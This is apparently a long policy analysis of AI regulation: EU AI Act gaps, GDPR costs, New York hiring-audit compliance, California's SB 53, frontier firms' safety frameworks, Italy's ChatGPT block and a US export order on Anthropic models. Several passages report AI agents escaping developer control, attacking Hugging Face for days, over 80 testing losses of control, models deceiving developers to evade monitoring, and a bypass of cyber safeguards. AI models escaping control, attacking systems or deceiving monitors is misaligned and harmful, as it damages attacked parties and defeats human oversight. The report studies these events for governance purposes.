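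It may also lack jurisdiction over these two incidents. The Act exempts research and generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers such failures. The Act's coverage may depend on whether the company was already selling the model it was testing. If the exemption applies, the Act has much the same gap that Kwon and Casper found in American laws on internal use.

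### Small firms and the cost of compliance

A firm that cannot afford to comply with a rule has to stop work, or never starts. Supporters of compliance rules often present them as non-restrictive because they don't order anyone to stop. The best-known evidence that such rules do restrict firms comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They found that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the law cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

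The law affected apps across the store, so the researchers had to rely largely on comparisons over time, and other changes to the store might explain part of the fall. Some of the missing apps may also have collected data without good reason, in which case their disappearance was partly what the law was meant to achieve. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell which of the apps that developers never released would have been useful.

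*Privacy and Market Concentration* by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found a related effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and other tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, more than 27,000 leading websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Websites seem to have cut back on suppliers when they expected enforcement and relaxed when it did not come.

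The AI Act should drive fewer products off the market than the GDPR did, because its expensive duties apply only to listed uses and certain products. But its fixed costs could be high for the firms it covers. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost equals 19% to 33% of a year's revenue for a firm with €1 million in annual revenue, but at most 0.33% for a firm with €100 million.

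These estimates concern the first draft of the Act, and later changes should reduce costs for small firms. Most firms with fewer than 250 staff can now use a simpler quality management system. Firms in the next size category, small mid-caps, and those below it can use a shorter form for technical documents. The maximum fine for a small or mid-sized firm is also now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. For a firm with €100 million in revenue, the maximum would be €3 million, or 3% of turnover, instead of €15 million.

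Frontier developers can easily afford compliance staff, so a rule that costs every developer the same amount barely slows them, but it may keep a competitor from entering the market. The Act could therefore be too restrictive for a ten-person company making hiring software and too weak for a company whose model can break into other people's networks. A moratorium limited to very large training runs would stop the biggest developers without directly affecting the small company.

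### Whether predictable rules help adoption

Defenders of the Act reply that uncertainty is expensive too. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic tool because it cannot judge the risk or predict how a court would rule after an accident. It could rely on a declaration backed by common standards, and the seller could meet one set of rules instead of up to 27. The British sandbox study supports part of this argument, since firms found investors more easily when regulation became less uncertain.

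Nobody can yet test the argument on high-risk AI, because the main rules have not started. The argument also depends on governments keeping to their timetable. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but the amending law took effect only on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money to meet the old deadline. As the new one in December 2027 approaches, many firms will remember that those that waited saved money.

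## Audit and disclosure laws in New York City and California

Europe has postponed its checks on hiring software until December 2027, but New York City has regulated the same kind of software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may let software rank or reject applicants if an independent auditor tests it for bias every year and the employer publishes the results. In January 2026, California began requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them. Both laws let companies proceed without waiting for permission, but rely on them to disclose facts that outsiders cannot easily discover. Researchers have checked how often New York employers do so.

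### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. Employers must commission an independent audit each year, post the results publicly and notify candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The civil penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

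The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8 (40 divided by 50). US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in court.

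*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can even leave out data from particular periods if the published results disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with how reliable the data are and which groups the tests include. They run an audit firm and have built software to automate these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a product to sell.

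### What 391 employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

The study could not show that any employer that disclosed nothing had broken the law, although its findings look like widespread non-compliance. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly, requiring that the software's output be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that it is exempt without having to tell anyone.

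When an employer posts nothing, an applicant looking at its website cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that its software is exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The rough estimate for compliance measures requires a compliance rate, which here could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted an audit.

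The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be fair by this measure, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Some employers may have dropped a biased tool before its audit became public, which would be a benefit of the law that nobody could measure.

The New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later reviewed how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His audit found enforcement "ineffective", with faults in the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 potential cases, according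 to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100percentbronx, 2025). The students had much the same problem. Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections because applicants often don't know that software screened them. A cheap improvement would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, why. An inspector could then check the declaration, and a false one would be a clear violation.

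### Company safety frameworks

California's law builds on documents that frontier developers were already writing voluntarily. Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic made conditional promises, such as introducing stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

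These promises seem to have changed some products. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own policy and credits it with leading the company to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. A company may judge itself generously in such a review, but a working filter is better evidence that the promises had an effect than a new document would be.

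The thresholds proved much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

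OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

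### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that SB 53 has no "kill switch" requirement or rigid testing regime, and that it allows 15 days for incident reports, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

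The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers and have extra duties. The table combines the bill's text (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) with a summary (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*).

| Duty | Who has it | What the developer must do |
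|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly and publish changes within 30 days |
| Model reports | All covered developers | Publish a report with each new frontier model; large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state's emergency office a summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months |
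| Incidents | All covered developers | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | All covered developers | Not punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations; large developers must also provide an anonymous channel |

Developers must also avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

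As in the EU, whistleblowers may reveal more than formal reports do. But California's rules mainly protect employees who assess or manage safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has weaker protection under these rules.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 might not have met either condition.

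New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. The New York law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

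### Alleged breaches in 2026

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had decided to treat as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment if the company uses a model with that rating widely inside the company. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

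OpenAI replied that its own wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

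The watchdog's reading of the text is better. OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy in its explanation of the danger, but the list of required safeguards does not include it as a condition. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July worked independently for days, so OpenAI could not easily use the same defence for them.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give each a tier from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

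OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its safety work, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how that work met regulatory requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, so publishing results under it did not provide one. This allegation is the easier of the two to check, since anyone can look for a tier in a published report.

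### The attorney general's lawsuit

In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In September Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which his office describes in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

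The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The complaint says OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of an escape and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

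In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta's office disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

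Bonta brought the case under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 for each violation, but he also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 relies mainly on fines, and an order to test models differently could restrict OpenAI's research far more than a fine of a few million dollars would.

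SB 53 may still have been useful despite the lawsuit, since a public promise also gives officials something to compare with a company's conduct. But the state found the gap between 80 incidents and 27 through subpoenas after a disaster, and the routine reports had not revealed it to the public. By early December, neither of the Midas Project's allegations appeared to have led to a fine under SB 53.

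### What happened to the promises to halt

Anthropic's original policy implied a conditional moratorium. In the wording that PC Gamer quotes, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

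Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also hoped governments would act as models became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly. Some safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to put in place. For example, the think tank RAND had described the highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

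Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, keeps two narrower promises to delay development and deployment:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

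Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and some of them are careless. This gap follows from Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would do harm in that situation, which is also the one that people worried about an AI race most expect. In the other two cases, Anthropic would have to judge rivals' secret models and safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

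The new policy adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The public could learn more from these measures than from the old policy, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop. The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

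OpenAI retained its promise to halt, at least on paper, and had to apply it in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* that several safety experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't say directly whether they had. The definition of Critical left room for argument because one of its two tests requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough.

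On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for another model, Astra. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and paused some training, but other work continued. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and customers had the model within days.

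Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, as "halt further development" might suggest it would. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate standards, and it had written new ones by the time it confirmed the rating. Outsiders cannot tell when those standards were complete, or whether the continuing work met them. The promise probably added to the pressure for stricter security, though the Hugging Face attack would have created plenty of pressure by itself.

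The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies have therefore made their strictest promises depend partly on what competitors do.

### Keeping every promise in a weak framework

SB 53 does not require developers to promise a halt, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company could write a framework with high thresholds and vague safeguards, follow it, and release a dangerous model without violating the law's framework requirement.

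The law may discourage ambitious promises. OpenAI exposed itself to the September allegation by promising a specific tier for each risk, and the Midas Project would have had much less to check in a vaguer document. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance document separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in the compliance document. This separation makes sense for a company facing several laws, but it could leave the most demanding promises in the safety policy, which is harder to enforce. The ban on misleading statements should still stop a developer from promoting a voluntary policy that it ignores.

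### What an audit could add

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't give those assessors a right to inspect anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims.

They want auditors to see much more than a finished model. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, how the company trained it and divides up its computing power, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors would also examine internal use. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

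The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

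An auditor with access to OpenAI's incident records might have noticed that the company disclosed only 27 of 80 losses of control. Staff interviews could show whether the Critical standards for Astra existed before the work that required them. But a company determined to hide something could probably still do so at level 1 or 2.

Auditors find it difficult to stay independent when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm. They also suggest a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one that supervises American financial auditors. New York City's law also requires independent auditors, but employers hire them, and the comptroller found that the city seldom noticed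 when an audit was missing.

Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if a model or its surrounding software changes, so the proposal combines occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and new checks after a release or serious incident. An annual audit like New York's would miss several generations of updates to a frontier model.

An audit can address weak frameworks only if the auditor uses a standard that the company did not write. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. This is more useful, but somebody still has to decide what adequate safety means for a model as capable as Astra.

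Under their plan, an auditor could not stop a developer from training its next model, even after a damning report. The full version of the report would go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators. Insurers or government buyers might then refuse to deal with the company.

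## Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

Unlike auditors, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can order a company to stop. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for four weeks. The Garante wanted OpenAI to obey privacy law, not to keep ChatGPT out permanently, and it let the service return once the company had made a set of changes.

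### The order of 30 March

A data breach affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information less than four months after the service became public, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, received a report of the breach on 20 March. Ten days later its president signed an emergency order, which its board ratified on 8 April. The order relied on the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data.

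The Garante gave four main reasons, most of which it restated when it later fined the company, in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024):

- OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data.
- The company had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI intended the service for people over 13 but did not check anyone's age, so younger children could see unsuitable answers.

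OpenAI responded by disabling ChatGPT for users in Italy, which was arguably less than the order required. DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023) describes the order as covering the data of people in Italy generally. That would include people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details were in its training data, and disabling access did not change what the model had already learned from them.

### What OpenAI changed

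According to Mondaq, OpenAI asked for a meeting, and the Garante found the company cooperative. On 11 April, twelve days after its first order, the Garante issued a second order setting conditions for lifting the block. The Garante's statement *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet the main conditions. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let users and non-users exercise their rights over that data, and settle the legal basis for training on users' data. The Garante also required age checks and, by 15 May, an information campaign in the Italian media.

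ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added a page explaining to users and non-users which personal data it used for training (Lewis Silkin, *At the speed of AI*, 2023). It had also introduced an age check and a form people could use to opt out of having their data used for training.

The changes concerned the service around the model, except for the form that let people keep their data out of future training. The Garante did not make OpenAI retrain the model, remove information about Italians from it or delay its successor. The condition on legal basis applied to training, but OpenAI could meet it by justifying its use of data, without changing the model. A better privacy notice could not stop ChatGPT from producing false statements about people. In April 2024, a year after the service returned, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority about the accuracy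 of ChatGPT's data.

At least one change, the new form for refusing training, was available to people across the EU, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, which relays a Reuters report. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) partly credits regulators in several countries for larger steps, including OpenAI's European office, data protection officer and separate European privacy policy, and says that "none of that would have happened on a voluntary basis". This is probably too strong, because OpenAI told an Italian court that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order.

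### What the block cost software developers

The best-known estimate of the block's harm is that Italian programmers' output fell by half. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) finished while the block was still in place. They studied 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in activity among the 1,786 users in Italy with changes among the rest, who were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available.

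The 50% figure refers to software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can install, by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block reduced this by about 1.2 percentage points, but only in the first two working days. Neither their total activity nor their broader output of code changed significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Releases are also rare, so "output fell by half" is a poor summary of these results.

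Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that people in Italy evaded the block. On its first working day, an index of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher than the researchers would have expected without the block, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average rise over the working week was about 21 points. Searching for a VPN does not prove that anyone used one, but the use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%. Ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The researchers suggested that developers lost time finding a way around the block and then went back to work as usual.

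A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it began. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, though Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for improvements. Less experienced users in Italy became slightly more productive. They were about 10% more likely to do some work on GitHub on each of the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise, or had been distracting them.

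*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about beginners. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. During the block, Italians' output (new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge changes) fell by 6.4%. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up about 8% fewer new programming languages, although the evidence for this was weaker.

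Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study missed the damage because it covered only a few days. That can't be the whole explanation, since they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined since 2017 as a beginner, which was about half of their sample. The longer study is better for judging a four-week block, but the disagreement about beginners is unresolved.

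On this evidence, the average loss was somewhere between nothing measurable and about 6% of developers' public work for a month. The effect of losing ChatGPT could be larger, because developers who used a VPN still had access. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology. But Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in output in programming languages that Copilot did and did not support, so few developers seem to have switched to it.

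Financial studies suggest wider costs. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed firms, with greater losses for small and new companies. Four weeks without a chatbot is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Investors did not know how long the block would last, and may have feared further restrictions. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that analysts' forecasts became less accurate and that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, which makes trading more expensive.

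None of these studies puts a value on the privacy that Italians gained, so they cannot show whether the block was worth its cost.

### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. In its decision, dated 2 November, the Garante found that OpenAI had started training without identifying a legal basis, had given people too little information, had not provided for age checks and had failed to report the 2023 breach to it.

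The Garante also found that OpenAI had never carried out the information campaign it had ordered in April 2023. The campaign was due by 15 May, more than two weeks after the service had returned. By then the Garante had lifted the block, its best means of pressure, and could only impose a second one or pursue a slow case for a fine.

OpenAI challenged the decision. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), addresses only which country's authority could decide the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an office in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that office is. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante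 had formally opened its case for penalties. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the whole case to Ireland.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the part of the case about continuing ones. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that the court was wrong to reject this distinction. It questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a recognised office there, and if Ireland can't, nobody can. A company could then launch a product unlawfully, open an EU office while regulators are investigating, and escape a fine for its conduct at launch.

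The Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that the Garante might appeal, and that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The annulment did not undo the block or the changes OpenAI had made to end it. The court also noted that the GDPR still lets any affected authority take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another country's authority leads. A national regulator may therefore find it easier to block a service for a few weeks than to fine the company afterwards.

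### DeepSeek stayed away

The Garante tried the same method on a less cooperative company at the start of 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had gained millions of downloads within days, and the Garante (2026) reports restricting the use of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the service. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, DeepSeek did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. The restriction, at first temporary but now indefinite, kept some Italians from giving personal details to the official service, but it does not seem to have made DeepSeek adopt changes like OpenAI's.

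The Garante had a named target and a suitable law against both OpenAI and DeepSeek, but OpenAI had more reason to return to Italy. It had been selling subscriptions since February 2023 and was already setting up in Ireland. Authorities in Spain, France, Germany and Poland also began investigating ChatGPT that spring, so OpenAI had to consider the whole European market. A dozen European authorities have investigated DeepSeek too, but it has no office in the EU and has apparently been willing to do without its Italian users.

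The Garante's conditions also allowed ChatGPT to return quickly. The Garante published them within two weeks, whereas the US government took three years to replace its 2014 pause on virus research with a review process. OpenAI could write a notice and add a form in less than three weeks. If the Garante had insisted that ChatGPT never state a falsehood about a real person, OpenAI could not have complied by 30 April, and either the Garante would have had to drop the demand or OpenAI would have had to stay out of Italy. A short block meant to make a frontier model safe would face the same difficulty, because nobody knows how to fix a model's tendency to deceive or escape control in three weeks.

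The Garante could block ChatGPT quickly because it used an existing law, the GDPR, rather than waiting for the EU AI Act, whose duties on general-purpose models began more than two years later. But the GDPR also limited what the Garante could ask for, since it protects personal data and does little to address cyberattacks or biological weapons. To act this quickly against other dangers, a government needs a law that already covers them, as the United States had when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

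Data protection law can also restrict training, especially when a regulator acts early. In June 2024 Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public posts by adults in Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the pause lasted nearly a year, and that Meta resumed with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures such as removing identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the same authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases kept a whole category of data out of training, at least for a time, though neither company had to stop training on other data. The Italian block, by contrast, led only to a form that let individuals refuse the use of their own data.

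## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Like the Garante, the US Commerce Department used an existing law to take an AI service offline at short notice. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone. The models were back within three weeks, but the order changed how other developers saw the government's new review of AI models. President Trump had created that review ten days before the order, and it was supposed to be voluntary.

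### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Trump responded on 2 June with an order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

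Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, but industry leaders objected that such a long review would help China catch up. The final order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

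Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about this, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

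At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the danger. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for all of them that night. Its older models stayed available.

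The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave a preview to about 20 companies instead. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

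### Why using a chatbot might count as an export

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses, under a 2018 law. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which knowledge is shared without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a French colleague who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to France.

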